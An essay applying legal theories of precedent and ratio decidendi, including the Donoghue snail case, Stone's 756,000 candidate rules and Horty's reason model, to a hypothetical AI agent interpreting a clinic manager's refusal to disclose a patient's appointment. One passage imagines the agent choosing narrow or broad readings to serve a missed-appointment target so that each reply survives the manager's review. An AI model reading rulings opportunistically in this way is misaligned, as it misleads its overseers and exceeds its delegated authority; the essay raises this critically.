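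If the manager adds, "We can't confirm who he is," the manager has picked out one fact as material and left the family relationship and the lift unmentioned. Goodhart presumes that unmentioned facts were immaterial, so the holding becomes that the agent should not give an appointment date to anyone the clinic cannot identify.

The table compares what the two holdings require. It leaves out that "Don't tell him" is also an order about this particular man, which still applies to him whatever the holding is.

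| Request | "Don't tell him" alone | With "We can't confirm who he is" |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | refuse, if "son" rather than "daughter" is only a fact of person | refuse |
| Second email | unclear, because the patient's silence may matter | refuse |
| Phone call | not covered | refuse, unless the number confirms who he is |
| Stranger | not covered | refuse |
| Ambulance crew | not covered | depends on whether "appointment date" is only a fact of kind |

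The agent needs to know the manager's reason to judge whether the patient's silence matters. If the manager gave no reason, the worry may have been about the patient's consent, and her failure to object might then be relevant. Once the agent knows that the worry was about identity, it can disregard her silence.

If an agent follows the procedure strictly, six words from the manager change the holding from very narrow to fairly wide, even though the manager may have said them in passing. The presumption against wide principles does not prevent this, because Goodhart applied it only when the judge had given no sign of which facts mattered. It would be safer to treat facts the manager never mentioned as undecided, especially since the manager was answering a message and had no need to repeat its contents.

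The ambulance crew's request raises a different problem, because Goodhart's procedure starts by discarding facts of kind but has no rule for where to stop. If the agent treats an appointment date as just one kind of patient information, then allergies are another, and it must refuse the crew. But patient information is also just one kind of information, and an agent that generalized that far could not even tell a stranger the clinic's opening hours.

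Samek describes how the legal scholar D.P. Derham tried to make the inquiry more definite by looking at the question the parties had asked the court. If the House of Lords has decided that a wife cannot claim damages for losing her husband's company when someone negligently injures him, a lower court faced with the same question must give the same answer. Samek replies that lawyers would word the next question differently. The clinic's agent writes all the questions itself, so it could avoid an earlier answer this way without noticing. It would do better to quote the old question and answer whenever it asks the manager about a similar case.

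### Do the reasons really not matter?

In a student essay that shares Goodhart's title, *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case*, Priestley (2018) collects several objections to leaving reasons out of the holding. One is that Lord Buckmaster dissented in *Donoghue v Stevenson* without setting aside any of the facts on which the majority relied. This objection does little to weaken Goodhart's theory, because he claimed only that the facts and the result together make up the holding, not that the facts force every judge to the same result.

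Judges sometimes fail to find a holding at all, which is more awkward for Goodhart. In *Scruttons v Midland Silicones* (1962), Lord Reid said that he could not discover what the House of Lords had decided in *Elder, Dempster* (1924), even after long argument from the lawyers. Priestley argues that if a holding were just the material facts and the result, Lord Reid should have been able to work it out.

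Reasons can also affect how long a precedent lasts. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abandoned a rule about joint criminal responsibility that was more than thirty years old. It said that the court that introduced the rule had misread earlier cases and relied on questionable policy arguments. It did not criticize that court's choice of facts. Goodhart could answer that overruling a case is different from finding its holding, and that *Priestley v Fowler* had survived bad reasons for nearly a century. That answer is fair, but we need to know why the manager made the clinic ruling to know whether the manager would still stand by it if, for instance, the son's address turned up in an old record.

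### Which facts, and material for what purpose

In 1957 J.L. Montrose pointed out that the word "facts" is ambiguous. It can mean particular events, such as one man's email to one clinic, or classes of events, such as emails from relatives. Rules of law are about classes. The particular email will never arrive again, and to put it in a class, the agent has to choose between "son", "relative" and "person we cannot identify". Julius Stone developed this point into a general attack on the idea that a case has one holding.

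Goodhart returned to the subject in 1959 and hardly changed his theory. He wrote that one finds the principle of a case "by determining (a) the facts treated by the judge as material" and then the decision based on them. In 1930 he had written of "taking account" of the same two things. Lücke complains that Goodhart simply ignored Montrose's point.

Lücke still considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation of ratio decidendi yet proposed, and he tries to repair it. He takes "facts" to mean the actual facts of the case, leaving aside their date. A later court can compare the two cases directly, without turning those facts into a general rule, as judges do when they say that a case is "on all fours" with an earlier one. The precedent binds the court if the new case is similar and at least as strong for the same result.

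Lücke observes that a difference between cases can strengthen the argument for following a precedent as well as weaken it. This answers the objection that a precedent could never bind completely because some difference always turns up. Suppose *Hambrook* had been about a bystander with no connection to the child, and the bystander's family had won. A mother's family would then have an even stronger claim, and a judge who used the difference to refuse it would be defying the precedent. Lawyers say such a precedent applies *a fortiori*, or with greater force.

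The word "material" is ambiguous too. A fact can be material because it helps to justify the result, or because it belongs in the best general rule for future cases. The claim in *Hambrook* was certainly more persuasive because the woman was the children's mother, but that fact might not belong in the general rule if bystanders should also be able to recover. In *Barwick*, the benefit to the bank was one more reason to make the bank pay. Lücke therefore defends Willes, who was giving the strongest justification for that decision and had no duty to work out a rule for every dishonest employee. The House of Lords could widen the rule later without showing that he had been wrong.

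Lücke chooses the first meaning. The binding part of a judgment has to include every fact that gave significant support to the result, and anything wider that the judge states is a suggestion to later courts. A judge's narrow statement also doesn't rule out the cases it leaves unmentioned. If a statute gave a right to "parents and other close blood relations", a court could infer that Parliament meant to exclude everyone else. But if a judge used the same phrase to explain a decision, a later court should not draw that inference, and it could still extend the right to bystanders if it found a good reason.

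With this repair, the agent can apply even the bare "Don't tell him" to the stranger. Someone with no stated connection to the patient and no offer of help has a weaker claim to her appointment date than a man who says he is her son, so the agent should refuse. The ruling does not settle the son's phone call from a number on file, because the case for refusing it is weaker than the case for refusing his email. Nor does it settle the ambulance crew's request, since nobody's life depended on the lift. The agent still has to know which way each fact counts, and without a reason from the manager it has to guess. If the manager had refused because of a family quarrel, being the patient's son would have counted against the man, and the ruling would no longer settle the stranger's request.

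Lücke also thinks that Goodhart gave judges too much power. If a judge could declare the mother's relationship immaterial, and so bind later courts in cases about unrelated bystanders, the judge would be legislating. As with dicta, that worry does not apply to the clinic's manager. If the manager writes, "It makes no difference that he says he's her son," the agent should treat this as an instruction about the daughter and the stranger too.

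## How generally the facts may be described

Goodhart's procedure sorts the facts of a case into material and immaterial, but it gives no rule for describing the material ones. The man who emailed the clinic said he was the patient's son. If that was true, he was also a relative, and either way he was someone other than the patient. The legal philosopher Julius Stone argued in *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi* (1959) that a single case has a great many possible holdings, because lawyers can describe each of its facts in several ways, and that a later court picks one.

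### Nine facts about a bottle

Stone's example was the snail case, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). In August 1928 a friend bought Mrs Donoghue a ginger beer in a café in Paisley. The bottle was sealed and made of dark glass, so nobody saw the decomposed snail inside until she had drunk some of the contents. She had no contract to sue on because she hadn't bought the drink herself, so she claimed £500 from the manufacturer for negligence. The House of Lords decided by three to two that, if her story was true, the manufacturer had owed her a duty to take care.

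Stone picked out nine facts and described each at several levels of generality. The table gives his list in shortened form.

| Fact | Descriptions, from narrow to broad | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What did the harm | dead snails; any snails; any harmful foreign body; any harmful foreign element, physical or not; any harmful element | 5 |
| What contained it | an opaque bottle of ginger beer; an opaque bottle of any drink; any bottle of drink; any container of things for human consumption; any container of goods for human use; any movable object; anything, including land and buildings | 7 |
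| The defendant | a manufacturer selling nationally through scattered retailers; any manufacturer; anyone paid to work on the object; anyone who works on it; anyone who deals with it | 5 |
| The danger | an object likely to become dangerous through carelessness; any object | 2 |
| The injury | physical; physical or nervous; any | 3 |
| The victim | a Scottish widow; a Scotswoman; a woman; any adult; any human being; any legal person, including a company | 6 |
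| The victim's link to the object | a gift from a retailer's customer; a purchase from that retailer; a purchase from anyone; a connection with a buyer; any lawful possession; any possession | 6 |
| The chance of discovery | nobody in between could find the harm by inspection; nobody could without making the goods unsaleable; nobody with a duty to inspect could; nobody the defendant would expect to inspect could; nobody a court would expect to inspect could | 5 |
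| The date of the lawsuit | 1932; 1932 or earlier; 1932 or later; any time | 4 |

A candidate rule combines one description from each row. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 756,000 candidates. The decision in Mrs Donoghue's favour does not determine which of them a later court should use.

Many of these rules overlap, and many are nested, so that one covers everything another covers and more. A rule about any bottle of drink includes every case under a rule about opaque bottles of ginger beer, if both describe the other eight facts the same way. The narrowest candidate uses the first description in every row and protects Scottish widows who find dead snails in their ginger beer and sue in 1932. The broadest uses the last description in every row and requires anyone who deals with anything to take care for everyone who might come to possess it.

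The possible rules between these two can't all be ranked from narrowest to broadest, because a rule can be narrow about the drink and broad about the victim. For example, a rule protecting anyone who drinks ginger beer overlaps with one protecting women who drink anything, but neither contains the other.

When a new case comes up, each of the 756,000 candidate rules either covers it or doesn't, so there are only two possible answers. The number of rules therefore matters less than it seems to. The problem is that thousands of rules usually support each answer.

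### Who picks the level

Stone separated two meanings of "ratio decidendi". The descriptive ratio is the reasoning that led the first court to its decision. The prescriptive ratio is the reasoning that a later court must follow. Goodhart's theory derives the second directly from the first, since it makes the first judge's choice of facts binding on later courts.

Knowing exactly how a decision-maker reasoned does not settle what the decision requires of others. Suppose the clinic's manager remembers every thought behind the reply to the agent, and those thoughts were about a man, a lift and an appointment. If the manager never considered an ambulance crew, remembering those thoughts will not show whether the ruling covers one.

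In Stone's view, a later court settles the question when it meets a case in which the candidate rules lead to different results. Since the first decision fits all of them, the court has to decide which rule would be sensible and just in the new circumstances. Stone thought this explained how the common law had changed while judges went on citing old cases, and he did not regard it as a failure of the system.

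The clinic's agent also has more candidate rules than it needs, but that doesn't mean it may choose among them as freely as a court. Appeal courts have authority to develop the law, but the agent has only the authority over patient information that the clinic gave it. If the agent decides how generally to describe the facts, it takes over part of the manager's job.

### Strict for unwelcome cases, loose for welcome ones

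Courts make this choice in a recognisable pattern, which Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, described to students long before Stone wrote. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), he said that lawyers work with two contradictory views of precedent.

On the strict view, a later court re-examines the facts of the earlier case and limits the holding to what the first court really had before it. In the extreme version, the court confines the case "to its particular facts". Llewellyn parodies this as a rule that holds only for "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars". Lawyers understand that a court that confines a case in this way has in effect overruled it.

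On the loose view, the earlier court decided every point on which it chose to rest the case, even if it spoke far more broadly than the facts required. Lawyers often extend this to dicta. They use the strict view to get rid of precedents they dislike and the loose view to build on those they like, sometimes in the same brief. Llewellyn considered both views legitimate.

Lord Denning, a British judge, gave a pure example of the strict view in the late 1950s. He disagreed with an earlier House of Lords decision about a paint shop, and said it might bind the House "if there is another such paint shop anywhere", but not for anything else (Leggatt 2024, *Precedent in English Law*).

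The judges in *Donoghue* applied both views to the same two precedents. In *Heaven v Pender* (1883), Lord Esher, then Brett M.R., had said in very wide terms that people must take care not to endanger others. Lord Buckmaster, who wanted to dismiss Mrs Donoghue's claim, said the case was about unsound staging on somebody's premises and had nothing to do with making and selling goods. Lord Atkin, who wanted to allow the claim, agreed that Lord Esher's words were too wide but based his own principle on a limited version of them.

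The two judges switched approaches when reading *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), with Buckmaster taking the broader view and Atkin the narrower one. A coach driver had lost his claim against a man who had contracted with the Postmaster-General to keep the coach in repair. Buckmaster thought the decision protected the manufacturer of any article, since there was nothing special about a coach. Atkin confined it to claims based on breach of a contract because, as he read the case, the driver had alleged nothing else.

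### An agent that reads the ruling after seeing the request

An AI that waits for the new case before it settles on a reading can do the same thing. Suppose the clinic has also told its agent to reduce the number of missed appointments. The daughter writes, and giving her the date would help meet that target, so the agent reads the ruling as applying only to men who say they are sons. An hour later the stranger writes. Answering wouldn't help meet the target, so the agent now reads the ruling as applying to anyone the clinic cannot identify. A manager who checked either reply on its own might accept it, even though the agent based both replies on the target and not on the ruling.

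Even an agent acting in good faith will reach the same result if it first works out the best answer for the daughter and only then looks for a reading to support it.

Llewellyn saw one advantage in the double standard. The strict view is hard to use, so a weak judge stays bound by the work of better predecessors, while a skilful judge can escape their mistakes. This is less comforting when the later decision-maker is an AI, because skill at drawing distinctions doesn't show that the agent is a better judge than the manager of who should see patient information.

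The agent can protect itself and the manager by writing down how it interprets the manager's answer when it arrives, before it knows who will write next. Llewellyn's advice to students is a good guide to what it should write. He told them to read each case for its maximum value, the most that a court that welcomed it could fairly make of it, and for its minimum value, the part that even a hostile court could not avoid.

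If one reading is the narrowest and another the broadest, the agent only has to check those two. When the narrowest reading covers a request, every other reading does too, and when the broadest doesn't cover it, none does. Requests that the broadest reading covers but the narrowest doesn't remain open, and an agent that acts only when all readings agree would have to take them back to the manager.

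### Do the reasons pick out a level?

The obvious reply to Stone is that courts give reasons, which make some descriptions of the facts more plausible than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable and an article for human use, but a judgment read as a whole will tend to support one of these levels of generality. The encyclopedia acknowledges that the level is sometimes unclear, and that a court may give examples of a category without defining it.

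*Donoghue* supports the reply up to a point. Atkin argued that a manufacturer who seals a product leaves nobody else able to check it, so the consumer depends on the manufacturer's care. That argument doesn't depend on the contaminant being a snail or the victim being a widow. Those descriptions can therefore be dropped, which eliminates a large share of the 756,000 candidates.

Yet the reasons did not lead Atkin himself to a single level of generality. He began with "an article of drink", moved on to food in containers, then said he would confine himself to "articles of common household use", such as soap and cleaning powder. His concluding proposition is about "products". His best-known sentences, in which he tells people to avoid acts they can foresee are likely to injure their neighbour, do not mention goods. In the same judgment he warned other judges against stating the law more widely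 than they needed to.

His colleagues and the law reporters added more versions. Lord Thankerton rested his decision on the facts she had alleged, above all that the manufacturer had prevented anyone else from examining the drink. The Scottish law report of the House of Lords' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) opens with a summary about products "intended for human consumption", which would leave out the soap. The two dissenting judges insisted on the broadest version because they wanted the House to reject the duty. Lord Tomlin thought the duty would logically have to cover every manufacturer or repairer of any article, and Lord Buckmaster could see no reason to exclude the builder of a house.

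Llewellyn (1938), in *The Rule of Law in Our Case-Law of Contract*, observed that a judge who announces a rule as long established will often phrase it three different ways in one opinion, so Atkin was not unusually careless. The reasons in *Donoghue* rule out the silliest descriptions of the facts but leave several serious ones. A reader who relies on those reasons must also decide how generally to state the reasons themselves. "Nobody could inspect the bottle" and "the consumer had to trust the manufacturer" are both fair summaries, but they would lead to different results for a product that a shopkeeper could inspect but never does.

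### Later cases narrow the choice

Another reply is that courts do not have to get everything from one decision, since later cases show which facts mattered. The next important case on manufacturers, *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Ltd*, came within four years of *Donoghue*. According to ICLR, it concerned woollen underwear containing a chemical irritant that caused dermatitis. The Privy Council (1935), then the final court of appeal for Australia, applied *Donoghue* and held the manufacturer liable.

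After that, nobody could argue that *Donoghue* applied only to drinks, or to food and drink. The judges in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* said that a court need only "define the precise relationship from which the duty to take care is deduced". On that approach, the kind of product matters only so far as it affects the relationship between maker and user.

Stone's list gives a rough measure of how many candidates one more case can rule out. Mr Grant was a man, and his case involved no snail and nothing he had swallowed. If we strike out every candidate that requires a snail, something to consume or a female victim, 97,200 of the 756,000 remain. This one decision removes almost nine in ten, but it leaves Buckmaster's question about the house open.

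Stone could accept all of this. The House of Lords had not chosen a level of generality in 1932, so the Privy Council chose one itself in 1935, and its decision then bound others. Later cases do fix the level, but they do it by adding new decisions, which someone with the authority to decide has to make.

### A settled core

The last reply is that lawyers disagree only about borderline cases. Three years before *Donoghue*, Scottish judges rejected two claims over mice in ginger beer. Buckmaster called one of them indistinguishable from Mrs Donoghue's case, "excepting upon the ground that a mouse is not a snail". The judges on the other side also treated the mice and the snail as raising the same question, though in theory they could have distinguished them.

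Llewellyn's 1938 article explains how this is possible. He listed seven ways of getting a rule out of a case, from the ground the court expressly chose to whatever some later writer says the case decided. Each is correct, he argued, if a court chooses to use it. But the probabilities "move within a much narrower range" than the possibilities, and lawyers advise on the probabilities. The range is narrower more because judges react to new facts in fairly predictable ways than because the doctrine is fixed.

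This is the best answer to the alarming number, though it addresses a somewhat different question. Stone's claim was about what a decision logically requires, and he seems to be right about that. The settled core depends on what judges with similar training and ideas of fairness can be expected to do. A newcomer without that background could not find the core by studying *Donoghue* alone.

### "Son", "relative" and "anyone but the patient"

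The clinic's agent has only one ruling, so it cannot yet draw on later cases. It must rely on the manager's reason and whatever it knows about clinics.

If the manager had written only "Don't tell him", the ruling could be read as applying to the man as a son, as a relative, or as anyone but the patient. The first reading would not cover the daughter, the second would, and the third would also cover the stranger.

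The manager's reason, "We can't confirm who he is", makes all three descriptions look wrong. The manager refused the man even though he claimed to be the patient's son, so neither "son" nor "relative" explains the refusal. "Anyone but the patient" would keep out a son who had proved who he was. The descriptions widen from close family to everybody else, but the manager's reason concerns whether the clinic can identify the person asking. That reason can also be described more or less generally. The manager might have meant that the clinic can't confirm the man's identity from an email, or that it can't do so by any means, and how the ruling applies to the son's phone call from a number on file may depend on which the manager meant.

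The reason therefore helps the agent with the fact it mentions, but much less with the facts it leaves out. The agent still doesn't know whether the manager was protecting appointment dates or all patient information.

A small settled core remains. Hardly any manager who refused an unidentified son would help an unidentified daughter, so the agent can safely refuse her. That inference rests on general knowledge of how people run clinics, much as the judges knew that a mouse was as bad as a snail. The same knowledge is little help with the ambulance crew, because sensible managers would disagree about them. It also describes managers in general, and a single ruling gives the agent little chance to find out whether this one is unusual.

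The agent can make up for the lack of later cases by asking the manager about imaginary ones, but it should choose them carefully. *Grant* differed from *Donoghue* in several ways but had the same outcome, which showed that none of the differences mattered. Had the outcome been different, lawyers would not have known which difference was responsible. If the agent asks about the ambulance crew and the manager says "Tell them", it won't know whether the reason was the emergency, the callers' profession or the kind of information. It would learn more by also asking about an unidentified daughter who wants to know her mother's allergies when there is no emergency, because that request differs little from the original one except in the information sought.

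## Rules, results and reasons: three models of what binds

Suppose everyone agrees that the clinic's manager refused the son because he was unidentified. The agent still has to know what this refusal requires when the next request differs in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent describes this as a more interesting problem for philosophers than finding the holding, which occupies most lawyers.

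In the rule model, a ruling creates a general rule, and later decision-makers apply it. In the result model, a ruling settles only later cases that support the same outcome at least as strongly. In the reason model, a ruling ranks the reason for the decision above the reasons against it, and later decision-makers must follow that ranking.

### Rules, and the power to narrow them

In the encyclopedia's trust-property case, a trustee wrongfully gave property away, and the court ordered the recipient, who had paid nothing, to return it. According to the rule model, the court made a rule, much as a legislature could have, that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must return it, and then applied that rule to the dispute. This fits the way lawyers separate holdings from dicta, because the holding is the rule. It also makes courts more predictable, since a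 rule treats everyone in a class alike despite their differences.

A problem arises with the later recipient who used the gift as security for a loan. She too paid nothing for trust property transferred in breach of trust, so she meets every condition of the rule. If the rule worked like a statute, she would have to return the property unless a court with the power to overrule the first decision did so. But any court, however junior, may distinguish her case and let her keep the property.

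Joseph Raz explained this by saying that later courts have a limited power to amend the rule. As already described, a court that distinguishes a case may only add conditions to the rule, and the first case must still come out the same way. The philosopher John Horty illustrates these limits with a household. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because Emma is nine. Emma has done her homework but hasn't finished her dinner. The next night Max, who is twelve and has done neither, asks Jack for the same thing. Jack may change the rule to "children of nine or over can stay up unless they haven't done their homework". He may not change it to "girls can stay up", because that drops the age condition and would let a seven-year-old girl stay up. He also may not require children to finish their dinner, because the rule would then no longer cover Emma.

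The Stanford entry raises two objections to this account. First, common lawyers accept that a court replaces the old law when it overrules a case, but when it distinguishes one, they treat the law as having contained the exception all along. Second, rules are meant to provide predictability, and much of that would be lost if a court could narrow a rule whenever it found a suitable difference.

Raz suggested that a later court should make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if faced with the new facts. Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, proposed a presumption against distinguishing. The encyclopedia rejects both as descriptions of what courts do, since judges often distinguish a case without asking what the earlier court would have wanted, and they don't start from a presumption against it. That objection matters little for the clinic's agent, which has no such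 tradition to fit. It is sensible for a subordinate to ask what the manager would have said, and to be reluctant to make exceptions to someone else's decision.

### Rules without exceptions

The American theorists Alexander and Sherwin avoid the difficulty by giving up distinguishing. In *Ordinary Reason Applied to Law* (2012), they recognise only two plausible models of common-law reasoning. In the "natural" model, courts do whatever is best, all things considered, and give earlier decisions only the weight they would naturally have. In the rule model, courts treat rules announced by earlier courts as serious rules of decision. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, reports that they admit their model can't account for distinguishing. They consider this a minor drawback because they believe the alternative can't show how precedent constrains anyone.

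Strict rules may do even less harm when an agent follows them during office hours, because the manager can change a bad rule in a minute. But at three in the morning, an agent strictly following a rule against giving patient information to unidentified people would turn the ambulance crew away.

A more basic problem is that the strict model requires an announced rule, and the manager announced only the one about test results. The agent partly writes any other rule it draws from the reply, so it makes little sense for the agent to treat that rule as one it cannot amend.

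### Only cases at least as strong

The result model ignores the rule and compares the new case directly with the old one. It describes each case as a set of factors, which are facts that favour one side. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) states the test. A new case is at least as strong for the earlier winner if it contains every factor that favoured the winner in the old case and no factor for the loser that the old case lacked. The later court must then reach the same result. Otherwise the precedent does not bind it.

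If the first recipient of trust property had to return it despite acting in good faith, a later recipient who paid nothing and knew about the breach of trust must return it too, because her defence is weaker. Lücke's repair of Goodhart's theory works in much the same way, and some decision-support systems also rely on a fortiori comparison.

Under this model, the judge's reasons matter only as evidence of which factors were present, so facts the judge did not rely on still limit which later cases the decision binds. Suppose the person suing in the first trust case was a child, and the court listed this fact but did not rely on it. If being a child counts in favour of getting the property back, an adult's claim is weaker, so the precedent does not settle it.

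### A ruling as a ranking of reasons

Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, had earlier proposed the reason model in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005). He argues that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat it as correct. The holding lists the factors that the court considered sufficient for its result despite the reasons against it.

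The court in the trust case knew that the recipient had acted in good faith and that the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property. A later recipient cannot keep the property by pointing to her own good faith, because that would imply that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly. She can point to the loan, which the first court never had to weigh. A court that lets her keep the property need not amend a rule, because the first decision gave only a reason for returning trust property, and a new reason may outweigh it. McBride (2018) objects in *No Reasons* that Lamond misdescribes Raz's theory in important ways, so the contrast between the two theories may be less sharp than Lamond made it.

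Horty turned Lamond's idea into a set of definitions. In Mullins's version, they are roughly these:

1. A *fact situation*, X, is a set of factors, each favouring one side.
2. A *case* consists of a fact situation X, an outcome s and a reason R. The reason is the set of factors on which the court relied. All of them must be present in X and favour the side that won.
3. The case *ranks* a reason V above a reason U if U contains only losing-side factors that were present in X, and V favours the winner and contains every factor in R.
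4. A collection of cases is *inconsistent* if it ranks V above U and also U above V.
5. A later decision is *permissible* if the court can add it, with its reason, to a consistent collection without making the collection inconsistent. If one side has no reason that passes this test, the court must decide for the other.

The ranking covers every V that contains R because further reasons for the winner cannot weaken the winner's case.

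In Mullins's example, a passenger complains of discrimination after an airline refuses to carry his pet crocodile. The passenger loses because the crocodile presented a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. The decision ranks {risk} above {restrained}. Another passenger then brings a dog that presents a similar risk and is also restrained, but is an assistance animal. A court cannot find for this passenger on the ground that the dog was restrained, since that would rank {restrained} above {risk} and contradict the crocodile case. It can find for the passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, a reason the first court never weighed.

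The definitions also help to explain Raz's conditions. Horty proved that his model permits exactly the same decisions as a version of Raz's in which courts narrow a rule by adding exceptions for reasons on the other side. The Stanford entry had said it was unclear why lower courts should have a power with such peculiar limits. On Horty's account, a court must observe these limits to avoid contradicting how earlier courts weighed the reasons.

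### The clinic ruling in factors

To use either the result model or the reason model, the agent needs a list of factors. Here is one for the son's first email:

- **For refusal:** the clinic had not verified his identity, and nobody had consulted the patient.
- **For disclosure:** he presented himself as a close relative, he had a helpful purpose, and an appointment date is minor information.

The manager's only stated reason is the unverified identity. The ruling therefore ranks that reason above the other three factors combined (close relative, helpful purpose and minor information), and above any one or two of them.

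The table applies this list to the five later requests. For comparison, it includes a strict rule that the manager could have announced but did not: "Do not give patient information to anyone the clinic cannot identify." "Open" means that the ruling does not settle the request.

| Request | Factors for refusal | Factors for disclosure | Strict rule | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
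| Daughter | identity unverified; patient not consulted | close relative; helpful purpose; minor information | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Second email | identity unverified | close relative; helpful purpose; minor information | refuse | open | refuse |
| Phone call | patient not consulted | close relative; helpful purpose; minor information | open | open | open |
| Stranger | identity unverified; patient not consulted | minor information | refuse | refuse | refuse |
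| Ambulance crew | identity unverified; patient not consulted | emergency | refuse | open | open |

The daughter's request has the same factors as the son's, and the stranger's has fewer reasons for disclosure, so both models require the agent to refuse.

The result and reason models disagree about the son's second email. The patient now knows about the request, so one of the reasons for refusing has gone. Under the result model, the manager's ruling no longer binds the agent, because the case for refusing is weaker than it was. Under the reason model, the agent could justify giving him the date only by the family tie, the helpful purpose or the fact that the information is minor. Relying on any of these would mean ranking it above the unverified identity. The manager ranked them the other way round, so the agent must refuse. That seems the better answer, since the patient's silence is no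 evidence of who is writing.

The agent could avoid this conclusion by counting "the patient knows and does not object" as a new reason for disclosure. Mullins discusses this move, where a court treats the absence of a factor on one side as a factor for the other. It is sometimes plausible, as when a leash counts in a passenger's favour and a court therefore counts the lack of one against the passenger. But if a company sues a rival for stealing trade secrets, evidence that the rival bribed one of the company's employees would help the company's claim, while the absence of a bribe is no defence. The move is also risky when information is missing, because a record that doesn't mention a leash does not show that the animal was loose.

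The clinic's patient may not have read the message, or may have assumed that it came from her son, so it is better to treat her silence only as the loss of one reason to refuse. If she had replied "Yes, please tell him", the agent would have a new reason to disclose and the ruling would no longer settle the matter, though it might still be unclear whether she meant this man.

How the models treat the phone call depends on whether a number on file verifies the caller. If it does, the manager's reason is absent and neither model covers the call. If the agent decides that numbers are too easy to fake and gives this one no weight, the call has the same factors as the first email, and both models require refusal. In practice, verification comes in degrees. A number on file is better evidence than an unknown email address and worse than a passport shown at the desk. When factors come in degrees,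 the reason model is harder to keep separate from the result model. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) proposes a change to the definitions that keeps the two models separate.

Neither model settles the ambulance crew's request, because nothing in the manager's ruling ranks an emergency against an unverified identity. The agent still needs authority from another source to disclose the allergies, or a person who has that authority. A court that decided the crew's case would add its own ranking to the existing ones, and later courts would have to respect it. The agent should add only the manager's rulings, because otherwise its own guesses will start to bind it.

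The factors also help with the unidentified daughter who asks about her mother's allergies when there is no emergency. Medical details are not minor information, so she has one fewer reason for disclosure than the son had. Unless her purpose counts as a new reason, the agent must refuse under both models, because a manager who would not release an appointment date in these circumstances has even less reason to release allergies. The agent can reach that answer without deciding whether the original ruling covered only dates or all patient information.

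### When the two models agree

When there is only one precedent, it binds a new case under either model only if the new case contains no factor for the loser that the old case lacked. The result model also requires the new case to contain every factor that favoured the winner, while the reason model requires only those in R. If R includes every factor that favoured the winner, the two models cover the same cases.

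Suppose the manager had written, "We can't confirm who he is, and nobody has asked the patient." If we read this as a single reason, it includes both factors that favor refusal. Once someone has told the patient about the second email, neither model requires the agent to refuse. So a manager who gives a fuller reason may bind the agent less.

Later courts sometimes produce this effect by adding conditions to the reason in an earlier case, a practice Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation. Suppose a court has ruled that an airline must carry a dog because it is an assistance animal. A later court, faced with an unleashed assistance dog, could reread the earlier case as depending on both the dog's status and the fact that it was on a leash. The House of Lords did something similar with the doctrine of common employment, which protected employers from liability when one employee injured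 another. It reread the earlier cases as applying only when both employees worked in the same enterprise or activity.

Mullins shows that the reason model collapses into the result model if later courts may enlarge an earlier court's reason without limit. A later court could add to the reason until it included every factor that favoured the winner, and the earlier court's choice of reason would then make no difference.

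Horty regards the practice as overruling in disguise. Mullins also treats it as a kind of overruling, but a constrained one, because the new reason must keep the factors in the old one and can add only factors from the facts of the earlier case. This matters at the clinic because an agent has no power to overrule the manager's rulings, even if it may sometimes distinguish them. If the manager gave one reason for refusing the son, and the agent decides the refusal really rested on two reasons together, the agent has replaced the manager's reason with its own, which covers fewer requests.

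### Who chooses the factors

Horty's definitions apply only after someone has sorted the facts into factors. Stevens notes that the formal models omit this step, although theorists on all sides know how hard it is to interpret a judgment. She imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for doing the same. The parent claims to be consistent because one of the children has a missing tooth. If someone had listed the tooth as a factor, the parent's treatment of the children would be consistent under Horty's definitions.

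Even an obviously relevant fact can be read as several factors. In the trust case, the recipient "did not pay". The Stanford entry points out that this could matter because she paid nothing, less than a reasonable price, or less than the best price on the open market, among other possibilities. All of these descriptions were true of her, but they lead to different results for a later recipient who paid half the property's value.

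The clinic agent's list contains similar choices, such as describing the son's offer broadly as a "helpful purpose". If the agent had instead written "offers to drive the patient", a daughter who wanted the date so she could arrange a babysitter would have a different purpose. That purpose would count as a new reason for disclosure, and neither model would require the agent to refuse her. Stone's problem of how generally to describe the facts therefore also arises when choosing factors. Researchers have begun to test how well language models reason with factors, but an AI that reasons correctly from a badly chosen list will still misread the ruling.

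The agent can reduce the problem by sending its list to the manager with the original question. The manager could then correct the list and pick out the decisive factor in one short reply.

### Does anything except a rule constrain?

In *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, Alexander (2011) examines three models of precedent and concludes that only one is both constraining and coherent. Based on his work with Sherwin, he almost certainly means the rule model.

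Alexander's challenge to the reason model is strongest when the later court thinks the first decision was wrong. If the balance of reasons never favoured returning the trust property, almost any difference might seem enough to justify a different result, such as the first case involving jewellery and the second a house. Lamond answers that the court must ask whether the difference itself makes the argument against returning the property stronger than it was in the first case. If land raises no special considerations here, the court must follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that courts can generally make such comparisons.

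Horty's formal version avoids some of this difficulty because it relies only on which factors are present and how earlier decisions have ranked reasons, not on how much each reason weighs. An agent that thought the manager was wrong to refuse the son could still work out that it must refuse his second email. To that extent Alexander's claim seems too strong, because the agent has to act against its own view of the merits even though nobody has given it a rule.

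But any new factor for the losing side, however trivial, removes the constraint. If the daughter mentions that rain is forecast, an agent trying to help her can escape the ruling by listing bad weather as a new reason for disclosure. Lamond would require the rain to make a real difference, but the agent would then have to judge whether it does. Schauer's presumption against distinguishing would help by making the agent justify adding the factor.

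Stevens thinks that both rule-based and analogy-based accounts can be amended to meet the usual objections. She prefers accounts that include a direct comparison of the cases, because the comparison draws the judge's attention to the strongest argument for following the precedent and makes relevant differences easier to see. Such a comparison would be a useful check on an agent that has already found a reason to do what it wanted.

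### Several reasons, tests and layers

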